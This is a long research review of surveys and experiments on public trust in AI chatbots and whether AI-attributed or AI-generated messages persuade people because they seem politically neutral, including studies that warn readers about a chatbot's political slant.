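Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests why the two measures diverge. Conservatives have objected mainly to what chatbots say, and liberals to the closeness between technology executives and the Trump administration. A Republican can admire OpenAI but think ChatGPT leans liberal, while a Democrat may find ChatGPT's answers fair but distrust the people who control it. The 12-point gap is evidence about the maker's reputation and doesn't show that Democrats see a conservative slant in the answers.

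### Falling trust and rising use

On May 6, 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" 36% said not at all, up from 27% the previous August, and another 27% said only a little (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*).

Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing", and calculates net trust by subtracting the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. Average net trust across ten leading AI brands was 6.2 points at the start of 2025, peaked at 12.1 in October and fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Democrats account for much of the fall. Their net trust dropped from above 12 to 7.4, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

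This seems to contradict AP-NORC, which found doubts easing. Timing explains part of the difference, because a poll taken only in 2024 and 2026 would miss a peak in between. The questions probably explain more, since AP-NORC asked about facts and Morning Consult asked about AI and its makers in general. From Morning Consult's list of sixteen criticisms of AI companies, people most often chose misinformation (39%) and threats to jobs (38%). About 31% agreed that the companies put profit before the public good, the closest item to a suspicion of commercial motive. The list did not include political bias. People who lose trust in AI because they fear for their jobs can still think its answers are impartial.

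Use for news and politics is growing too, from a low base. A Pew Research Center survey from August 24 to 30, 2026, found that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Haner (2026) adds in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of those who ever get news this way say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

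Estimates of political use depend heavily on the question:

- In the Rainey Center's poll, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter.
- In a Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).
- In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that up to 44% sometimes do.

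How people use chatbots may be better evidence of perceived neutrality than what they say about trust. About 24% of Verasight's respondents said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen or heard. Among voters in the Rainey Center's poll who had used AI for political information or might do so, 43% named fact-checking as a purpose. People wouldn't normally ask a party spokesman to check the other party's claims, so someone who asks a chatbot to fact-check is treating it as a neutral judge, or at least as a quick way to find one.

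### Why the results seem to clash

People can have little trust in AI and still trust it more than the alternatives. Someone who rates chatbots four out of ten for trustworthiness and her elected representative two would tell AP-NORC that she isn't very confident in AI, and tell the Collective Intelligence Project that she trusts it more than her representative. Morning Consult found a similar pattern within a single survey. Most respondents had little or no trust in AI, but when asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, they gave AI companies a net score of −14, compared with −22 for news organisations and −28 for the federal government.

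The form of the question can't explain everything, however, since AP-NORC's respondents put chatbots last even when they rated fifteen sources side by side. Trust also varies widely by country. Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT averaged 9.7 points across the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average for the other countries it tracks. It was 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria. A global sample would therefore show more trust than an American one even if both answered the same questions.

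Survey results also depend on the mix of users and non-users. In the Rainey Center's poll, 59% of voters who used AI for political information trusted it, and trust was much lower among the rest. If it was 20% among the rest, a sample with 9% users would show about 24% trusting AI, and a sample with two-thirds users would show 46%, even if users and non-users held the same views in both samples. The Global Dialogues sample may well include many users. Its participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, and 67% of them said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month.

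By contrast, the gap between trust in a chatbot and trust in its maker also appears in the US. In Morning Consult's tracking, ChatGPT's net trust there was 18 points, while the published shares for OpenAI give a net trust of about 9. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because 44% of Americans had no opinion of the company. For Anthropic, 73% had no opinion. Many users have probably never considered who makes their chatbot or what that company wants, and a news story might be what first prompts them to.

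### What a survey can't show about persuasion

None of these polls measured whether AI had changed anyone's mind. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, which comes closest, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. But people are bad at judging what has influenced them, and becoming more certain of an existing view is different from accepting a message that contradicts it.

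The link between use and trust is also hard to interpret. People who trust chatbots may use them more, or people may come to trust chatbots by using them. People disappointed by a chatbot may also have stopped using it, which would leave mostly users who trust it. A one-time poll would look much the same in all three cases.

Low stated trust in AI doesn't mean that AI has little influence. About half of Americans have little or no confidence in AI's facts, yet ChatGPT persuaded many of DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents to give up their misconceptions. People who distrust AI in general may still see a particular reply as impartial, or they may find its argument good. They would answer AP-NORC's question the same way in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to show people the same text attributed to different sources.

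## Experiments that change only the name of the source

Like Hovland and Weiss in 1951, researchers who study AI can keep a text or chatbot the same and change only the source label, the statement of who or what produced the message. They randomly assign participants to see an AI's name or a person's, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be sampling error must come from the name.

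*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes two ways to compare AI's writing with human writing. Some researchers hide who wrote each text, so only the texts differ. Others truthfully say who wrote each one, so the text and the named source change together. The paper tentatively concludes that people tend to like AI's messages when they don't know the source, but prefer human messages when they do.

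*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes research by two Stanford teams. Robb Willer's team hid the authorship of messages on policies such as gun control and a carbon tax, and found AI's messages about as persuasive as people's. AI's reputation can't explain that result, because nobody had told the readers that an AI had written any of the messages. Zakary Tormala's team kept the message the same and changed the name of its source.

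Changing the source's name affects more than perceived neutrality. The name "ChatGPT" may suggest impartiality and wide knowledge, but also a tendency to make things up and no life experience. If some of these associations attract a reader and others put her off, their effects can cancel out. The result also depends on which human the researchers choose for the comparison.

### Openness to unwelcome arguments

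The best evidence that an AI label helps comes from *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), which reports four experiments with about 2,100 people. Each participant read a message that argued against their own view, and the researchers attributed it to either an AI model or a human. In the first two experiments, the message was about universal healthcare, and participants rated its source, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality being rated.

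| Sources compared | Bias | Informativeness | Persuasive intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another study participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| An expert on the topic | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

The first experiment had 457 participants and the second had 449. ChatGPT's ratings hardly changed between them, but the expert seemed more biased than the fellow participant and much keener to persuade. The gap in persuasive intent between ChatGPT and the human source grew from 0.42 to 1.28 points, almost entirely because the human source's rating rose. People may assume that an expert who writes about universal healthcare has a position to defend.

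In the third experiment, 529 people read a message about vaccination attributed to either Bard, an early Google chatbot, or a social media influencer. They rated Bard as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. When the message was attributed to Bard, they also said they were more receptive to the opposing position, more likely to share the message and more likely to look for further information (p < .001 for every comparison).

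The fourth experiment gave 665 people a message about gun control said to come from either an advocacy group or PaLM 2, a Google language model. Participants were again more receptive to the AI and more willing to share the message attributed to it. They also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side (an average of 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, against 36.0) and credited those people with more good traits (4.81 against 4.45).

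Tormala told Walsh that people tend to dismiss a person on the other side as uninformed, biased and out to win an argument. That is plausible, but a reader could prefer an AI to an advocacy group or an influencer without thinking the AI was neutral, because advocacy groups exist to persuade and many influencers make a living from it. The expert was a harder test, and ChatGPT still seemed less biased, but the paper gives receptiveness figures only for the comparisons with the influencer and the advocacy group.

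Participants also thought ChatGPT was more informative than the expert, although the text attributed to each was the same. Some of the extra receptiveness may therefore have come from perceived expertise. Receptiveness is a willingness to hear the other side, and a person can have it without changing their view. The paper mentions preliminary evidence that an AI source can help change attitudes, but gives no figures.

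### When readers can choose something else

Lu and colleagues showed every participant the message, but outside an experiment readers can scroll past it. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI source could attract people who avoid the other side's media.

In a conjoint experiment in September 2024, 2,011 Americans each saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Experiments of this kind vary several features at once to measure how much each one affects people's choices. The posts differed in their outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News" with no human involvement), their author, the slant of the headline, the issue and the number of likes, comments and shares. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The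 same headlines appeared under different outlets and authors, except that partisan outlets never carried headlines that favoured the opposing party.

Participants chose between two posts, so they would have picked posts from each source half the time if the source made no difference. They judged posts from an outlet on their own side more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with 41% for AI News and 40% for an outlet on the opposing side. When choosing which post to read, they picked these sources 58%, 45% and 42% of the time, respectively. The researchers had predicted that AI News would do better than the opposing outlet, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant on either measure. The pattern was the same for abortion and immigration, where an impartial source should be most valuable, as for veterans and infrastructure. Even people who trusted AI in general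 rated AI News no higher than the opposing outlet.

These readers did value neutrality. They preferred CBS News to AI News, and trusted neutral headlines about as much as headlines that favoured their own party. Either they didn't regard AI News as neutral, or they thought its other faults mattered more, and a conjoint experiment can't show which. AI News was also an unknown name beside three famous ones, but unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because a human byline raised trust by 11 percentage points over an AI byline, and readers disliked AI bylines at familiar outlets too. The sample excluded independents who leaned towards neither party, and these may be the readers who most want a neutral source.

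Hong, Chang and Tewksbury (2025) found in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* that participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones, but trusted the human journalists more and thought better of them.

People distrusted AI news before ChatGPT was released. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a 2022 paper, with more than 4,000 participants, in which labeling a news story "AI-generated" cut trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points.

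Six experiments published in 2021, with 6,728 participants in the United States, Spain and Poland, found that people were no more open to opposing political information when researchers attributed it to AI than when they attributed it to a person, or to a person with AI's help. Participants also considered humans fairer than AI at most tasks, such as moderating online content; the exception was recommending news. These results directly contradict those of Lu and colleagues, though people in 2021 had no experience of ChatGPT and may have pictured a much cruder system.

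### Fact-checks, bad arguments and medical advice

Partisans often suspect fact-checkers, so corrections might benefit from a source that seems neutral. In an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 Americans saw a false social media post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction. Partisans found the correction less credible when it cleared the other party. This gap was significantly smaller when the correction was attributed to an AI or a crowd of users, but it persisted when the correction was attributed to human experts or to experts working with AI. Even so, participants trusted the human experts most overall.

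Suppose readers rate an expert's correction 6 out of 7 for credibility when it helps their party and 5 when it helps the other party, but rate an AI's correction 4.5 in both cases. The AI has removed the partisan gap, but the expert is still more credible to the readers who least want to hear the correction. A smaller partisan gap therefore doesn't prove greater influence. The crowd label also reduced the gap, so the effect may depend less on the source being a machine than on readers having no single person to suspect.

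Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved. Fact-checks with an AI label still helped people tell true claims from false ones, including those who had no favourable view of AI beforehand. This is good evidence that the label does little harm, but it does not establish that the label helps.

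In medicine, the alternative to AI is a physician, whom most patients trust. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) gave 2,280 people identical advice and changed only the stated source. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they were told it came from an AI rather than a physician.

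Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, also looked at bias. They asked 1,502 Americans to rate advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible. In one scenario, a woman asked whether to freeze her eggs and received a neutral, conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning reply. The researchers expected participants to see less bias when the adviser was an AI. The slant of the reply affected how biased it seemed, but the adviser's identity did not significantly change that effect, which suggests that attributing a visibly slanted reply to an AI does little to make it seem less biased.

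Compared with other participants, people who were sceptical of the medical profession rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. An AI may gain credibility mainly among people who already distrust the human alternative.

Labels can also change how good an argument looks. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 people who correctly recalled the label, fallacious comments scored 3.35 on average under a human name, 2.48 under an AI's name and 2.35 with no label. Readers were apparently more forgiving of bad reasoning when they thought a person had written it, while the AI label raised scores only slightly. This makes it hard to separate the force of an argument neatly from the reputation of its source.

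### Whether the label changes minds

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured how much readers' attitudes shifted. In 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug importation, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

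Support for the policy shifted by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. With the AI label, the shift was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The planned sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels, so it could have missed a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect relative to the human label runs from −2.89 to 0.80 points. At the top of that range, the AI label would add 0.8 points, or about 8% of the average shift. Relative to no label, it would add at most 1.96 points, or about 20% of the shift, at the top of the interval. The comparison with no label is harder to interpret because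 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

Most people believed the labels. Among those who did, the AI label produced a shift 1.82 points smaller than the human label did (p = .063). For older participants, the difference was 3.13 points.

But Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies on which the parties had not taken sides. Few readers suspect a policy expert of partisan motives over geoengineering, so an AI label could do little to make the message seem more impartial. Both labels also mentioned expertise, which may have mattered more than whether the expert was human. And because every participant read a message, some of the 9.74 points may come from answering the same question twice, though that would not bias the comparison between labels.

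A plain AI label also made little difference in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), attitudes shifted by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 points without it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading article affected readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The researchers also warned some readers in advance about AI-generated information. The warning lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. If the article had persuaded readers largely because they trusted AI, its influence should have fallen too. But general trust covers accuracy as well as neutrality, so the warning may not have changed readers' belief that AI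 is impartial.

### Conversations under a false name

A chatbot can answer objections, so a conversation offers more chances to persuade than a single text does. In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those in the treatment groups had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, but the researchers told some they were talking to an expert or to a fellow participant who disagreed with them.

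Participants became less certain under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-participant label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. The researchers found no sign that people who considered AI objective and knowledgeable responded more strongly to the ChatGPT label.

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, takes the results to suggest that a message's content matters more than its supposed source. If so, AI could correct false beliefs on a large scale, but anyone could use the same methods to spread falsehoods cheaply. Goel adds that AI's messages could still become less persuasive if trust falls.

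Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief of theirs that experts reject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued against that belief over two rounds of conversation. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the name given to the source made no significant difference. A more human conversational style made no difference either.

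The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model in which neither the name nor the style matters. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. The rejected model had six extra terms, including every combination of name, style and type of belief, so the figure reflects the evidence against all six together. If each term contributed equally, the odds against any one of them would be about 9 to 1, which is only moderate evidence.

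The human label was also weak, because the researchers never said that the expert was human. In later comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Such checks are imperfect, because people became suspicious after the experiment began, and their suspicion may have depended on how the conversation went.

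Other work in the same line of research supports the view that the arguments themselves persuade people. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) varied features of such conversations across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a large label effect in the opposite direction to their prediction. The final sample was 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. In two of the groups, each participant spent three rounds talking with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities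 believable, the researchers wrote backstories, delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group talked to the chatbot about the fire department.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points out of 100 under the human label, nearly twice the drop of about 7 points under the AI label. The control group's confidence rose by almost 1 point. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation, and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

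The design probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, a test nobody in the AI group could fail, so the roughly 180 people left in the human group may have been more trusting than average. If the 87 had stayed and changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, the difference between the labels would have shrunk from 5.9 points to about 4, still in favour of the human label.

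Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and that attitudes to chatbots had worsened since the earlier studies. The choice of human sources may matter as much. A student or trainee has little power and no obvious stake in vaccines, while people who distrust official advice on COVID-19 may associate a chatbot with large institutions. The researchers also ask whether the AI seemed unusually partial or the humans unusually neutral.

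### Listening to a source and believing it

These studies disagree partly because they compared AI with different human sources. The AI label did well against an influencer and an advocacy group, about as well as a fellow participant in Goel and colleagues' experiment, and worse than a nurse or physician. The main exceptions are that Lu and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT less biased than an expert, and Ballot and colleagues' participants thought a student or trainee more neutral than an AI. None of the experiments that reported how much people changed their minds compared AI with an openly partisan source, such as the party spokesman in the earlier example, although perceived neutrality should help most in that comparison.

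Whether the message opposed the reader's view explains less. Perceived neutrality should matter more for unwelcome messages, because readers look harder for a reason to dismiss them. That could explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no label effect, since most of their readers had no strong view to defend. But in three separate studies, Goel, Boissin and Ballot and their colleagues had the chatbot argue against something participants believed, and none found that the AI label changed more minds. Most of these beliefs were about facts, though, and the result might differ for disputes over values.

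The outcome researchers measure matters more. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and US, in which evidence and a respectful tone made people more open to other views. Whether the counterargument came from a member of their own party made no significant difference. Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain* (2025) adds that participants' core political beliefs did not change. People can find an argument worth hearing and still reject it. Conversely, Ballot and colleagues' participants resented the AI more than the supposed human but still gave up some of their belief.

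Openness could still increase influence outside the laboratory. Suppose that 40% of people would read an argument from an AI, 30% would read it from an advocacy group, and it moves every reader by 5 points. Across the whole population, the AI would shift opinion by an average of 2 points and the group by 1.5. An experiment that gives people no choice about reading the argument, like Gallegos and colleagues', can't detect this advantage. Zoizner and colleagues did offer a choice, and people picked AI News only slightly more often than an opposing outlet, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage is possible, but there is little sign of it for news so far.

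### What mediation analysis can show

Lu and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues both argue that perceived neutrality helps to explain the effects they found. They use mediation analysis, which divides a label's effect into a part that occurs through a change in some perception and a part that doesn't. Suppose the label changes perceived neutrality by *p*, and the outcome differs by *q* between two people who saw the same label but whose neutrality ratings are one point apart. The part that occurs through neutrality is then *p* × *q*.

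In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the human label raised perceived neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with a further 5.65-point fall in confidence in the conspiracy theory. Multiplying the two gives about 3.9 points, roughly two-thirds of the difference between the labels.

*p* is a causal effect because the researchers randomly assigned which name each person saw. They didn't assign who found the partner neutral, so *q* may not be causal. People may come to see a partner as neutral because they found its arguments good, or as biased because they resented them.

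An invented example shows how badly this analysis can mislead. Suppose that a human name raises the share of people who change their minds from 30% to 50% out of politeness, and neutrality plays no part. Afterwards, those who changed their minds rate their partner's neutrality as 5, and the rest rate it as 4. The average rating is then 4.3 under the AI's name and 4.5 under the human name, so *p* is 0.2. Under either name, everyone who gave a 5 changed their mind and nobody who gave a 4 did, so *q* is 1. The product is 0.2, so the analysis attributes the entire difference of 20 percentage points to neutrality, even though politeness produced it.

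Ballot and colleagues note a version of this problem in their own study. They measured belief in the machine heuristic after the conversation, so participants may have rated the AI lower because it had argued against something they cared about. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a human. The paper warns that this is only a correlation. Some people may have conceded because they thought their opponent was an AI, and others may have guessed it was an AI because it had argued so well.

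A further difficulty for Lu and colleagues is that their three explanations overlap. Someone who likes a source for any reason may rate it as less biased, better informed and less pushy. The researchers then can't reliably tell from the statistics which of these perceptions made her more receptive.

### How far the claim survives

If AI persuades because it seems neutral, then labeling a source as AI must make it seem more neutral, and seeming more neutral must make it more persuasive. The first claim holds for some audiences and comparisons but failed badly in Ballot and colleagues' study. The evidence for the second is mostly correlational.

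Neutrality could still matter even though the label effects are weak. In the earlier model, a source's influence depended on the probability that it was neutral (*n*) and on how often it was right when neutral (*a*). Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is 95% likely to be neutral and, when neutral, right 80% of the time. She thinks a human expert is 80% likely to be neutral and, when neutral, right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 3.4 for the chatbot and 3.3 for the expert. If she initially thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, hearing it from the chatbot raises this to 59%, and hearing it from the expert raises it to 58%. An experiment that swapped the names would find almost no difference. Yet if she came to think the chatbot was only 50% likely to be neutral, hearing the claim from it would raise her belief from 30% to only 39%.

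The finding that people respond equally to an AI and to an expert doesn't settle whether AI's influence is fragile. It may mean that the source hardly matters, or that both sources are credible enough for different reasons. The second explanation requires AI's advantages and disadvantages to cancel out, and it would be odd for that to happen in policy essays, misleading articles and debates about conspiracy theories alike. It is also hard to reconcile with Goel and colleagues' finding that people who considered AI objective responded no more strongly to seeing it named as the source. For the average message, these experiments better fit the view that persuasion comes mostly from the arguments.

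Apart from the preliminary evidence that Lu and colleagues mention, none of these experiments found that an AI label changes more minds than a human one. Perceived neutrality may still make readers more willing to listen to an unwelcome argument when the alternative source is a campaigner or someone else they already distrust.

Changing the source's name tests neutrality only indirectly. A more direct test keeps the AI as the named source and changes only what people believe about its politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this by randomly assigning 2,144 Americans to read different information about ChatGPT's possible bias, or none, before ChatGPT tried to persuade them.

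## Experiments that tell people the AI is politically slanted

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment online between December 17, 2025, and January 4, 2026. To find people who disagreed with the consensus of academic economists, they showed everyone six pairs of opposing statements and asked participants which statement in each pair they believed, and how strongly. The six misconceptions were that tax cuts pay for themselves, that the government should cut spending in hard times as a household does, that rent control improves affordable housing, that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, that trade deficits are bad, and that buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

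About 93% of the people they recruited agreed at least moderately with one or more of these. The researchers picked one of each person's misconceptions at random, and had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, argue against it for three rounds. They told it to use whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best, without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, each of four randomly assigned groups saw a different screen:

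- The control group saw only a request to wait.
- A second group read a general warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral, although ChatGPT learned from diverse data and its developers try to reduce bias.
- A third group read a light party warning. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, which could bias it subtly against conservative positions. Democrats read a matching text about cable news, X and conservative websites.
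- The fourth group read a strong party warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of the two together.

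All the facts about Altman were true, and both photographs were real. His record could make ChatGPT look aligned with either party.

### How much persuasion the warnings cost

| What respondents read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| General warning | about 1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
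| Light party warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Strong party warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The strong warning also reduced the share of people who entirely gave up their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Telling people about Altman's politics added only 0.07 points to the effect of the light warning, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the drop in persuasion came from one paragraph about training data, so a chatbot can apparently lose influence without any scandal about its maker.

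The general warning's effect was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.20, so it could have reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by up to a sixth without the study detecting it. The warning was also partly reassuring, and it gave readers no reason to expect a slant in any particular direction.

The figure of 28% may be too low, for two reasons. First, the researchers selected people because they had just agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. The researchers couldn't measure this drift because they had no group that talked about something else. If drift accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's own effect would be 1.00 point and the strong warning would have removed 34% of it. Second, only 76% to 80% of respondents correctly recalled afterwards which bias, if any, the researchers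 had mentioned. If the warning had no effect on the rest, it reduced ChatGPT's persuasion by about 36% among those who recalled it correctly. However, people can react to a warning and then forget what it said.

DiGiuseppe and Robison report no later survey, so we don't know how long the loss lasts. Distrust of the source faded within weeks among Hovland and Weiss's students, so the warned respondents might also have moved toward ChatGPT's view later. But a later survey would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers partly withdrew the warning at the end of the study by telling respondents that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

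### Party and prior suspicion

The earlier model predicts that telling people a chatbot is slanted will have little effect on those who already think so. Even without a warning, Republicans suspected ChatGPT of slant more than Democrats did, perhaps because of the political campaign against "woke AI". The party warnings raised suspicion in both groups until the difference between them was no longer significant. Democrats had more trust to lose, and the warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness more among them, as predicted. But this difference between the parties could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), and the study was too small to compare them reliably.

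DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the warnings' effect did not differ significantly by strength of partisanship, hostility to the other party, knowledge of the topic, or prior trust in AI. The result for trust does not rule out that the warnings worked by making people doubt the AI's neutrality. People who began with more trust might be expected to lose more, but the researchers measured trust by asking whether chatbots give reliable information, and someone can doubt that while still thinking they take no side.

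### What warned people did in the conversation

Respondents could have resisted ChatGPT by making less effort, if they saw little point in debating a biased machine, by dismissing its evidence, or by arguing back. To find out which they did, the researchers had another OpenAI model read transcripts two at a time and judge which person was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. The model compared each of 2,010 transcripts with about 60 others. A statistical model then converted the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

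People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, though that measure was less reliable. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people look for interpretations of the evidence that suit their party.

That explanation is plausible, but a careful reader with no party loyalty might behave the same way. The judging model's instructions classed demands for justification as argumentative, along with counterarguments and criticism, and someone who learns that an adviser may be slanted has good reason to ask for more justification.

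The strong warning also changed what people thought of AI afterwards. They rated ChatGPT's arguments as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 less willing to use it to challenge their opinions again. Support for politicians using AI to research policy fell by 0.24. General trust in chatbots to give reliable information fell by only 0.10, so a warning about political slant seems to affect political uses of a chatbot more than its general reputation. For comparison, people who saw the warning agreed with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations more than the control group did after the conversation.

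### Lost neutrality or partisan hostility

One explanation for the 28% drop is that ChatGPT had been more persuasive because it seemed neutral, and the warning removed some of that advantage. Another is that the warning made people associate ChatGPT with the other party. People may resist anything they associate with that party, whether or not they had ever thought of it as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison leave both possibilities open by attributing the drop to "perceived neutrality (or perceived partisan alignment)".

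The two explanations make different predictions, depending on which party ChatGPT is said to favour and which party would welcome its correction:

| Party ChatGPT is said to favour | Party the correction suits | Prediction if lost neutrality is the cause | Prediction if hostility is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party | The other party | Less persuasion | Less persuasion |
| The other party | The respondent's own party | Little change | Less persuasion |
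| The respondent's own party | The respondent's own party | Less persuasion | No loss, perhaps a gain |

Suppose a Democrat who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves reads that ChatGPT leans conservative. If ChatGPT then tells her that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, that claim goes against its supposed slant, so she should believe it about as readily as before if slant is her only worry. She might still resist it if she now sees ChatGPT as Republican.

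DiGiuseppe and Robison divided respondents by whether their misconception agreed with their own party's position. The warnings still reduced persuasion, which counts against the purest version of the neutrality explanation. But the test is rough. They treated worry about trade deficits and support for buying American as contrary to the Republican position, which describes the party before Trump better than the party since. Many people also may not know which party a claim about trade deficits helps, in which case they can't discount it selectively.

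A reader might also take the news about training data to mean that ChatGPT is generally unreliable. That would make everything it says less persuasive, whichever political side it favors, even if the reader feels no hostility toward it. This is plausible because Jones and colleagues found that people struggle to tell errors from deliberate attempts to mislead.

The case in the last row of the table would best distinguish the two main explanations, but no group in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If a Democrat who believes in self-financing tax cuts became harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT leans left, hostility couldn't be the reason.

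### Warnings and labels that leave party out

Another way to separate the explanations is to warn people of one-sidedness without mentioning a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026) did this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbots argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

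The warnings reduced attitude change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also read which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warnings lowered general trust in AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant.

Partisan hostility is unlikely to explain this result, since the warning didn't connect the chatbot with any party. The result therefore supports the view that people discount a source once they stop seeing it as impartial, and it makes neutrality a more credible explanation for DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. However, the warning was as much about persuasive intent as about slant, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing such intent reduces persuasion.

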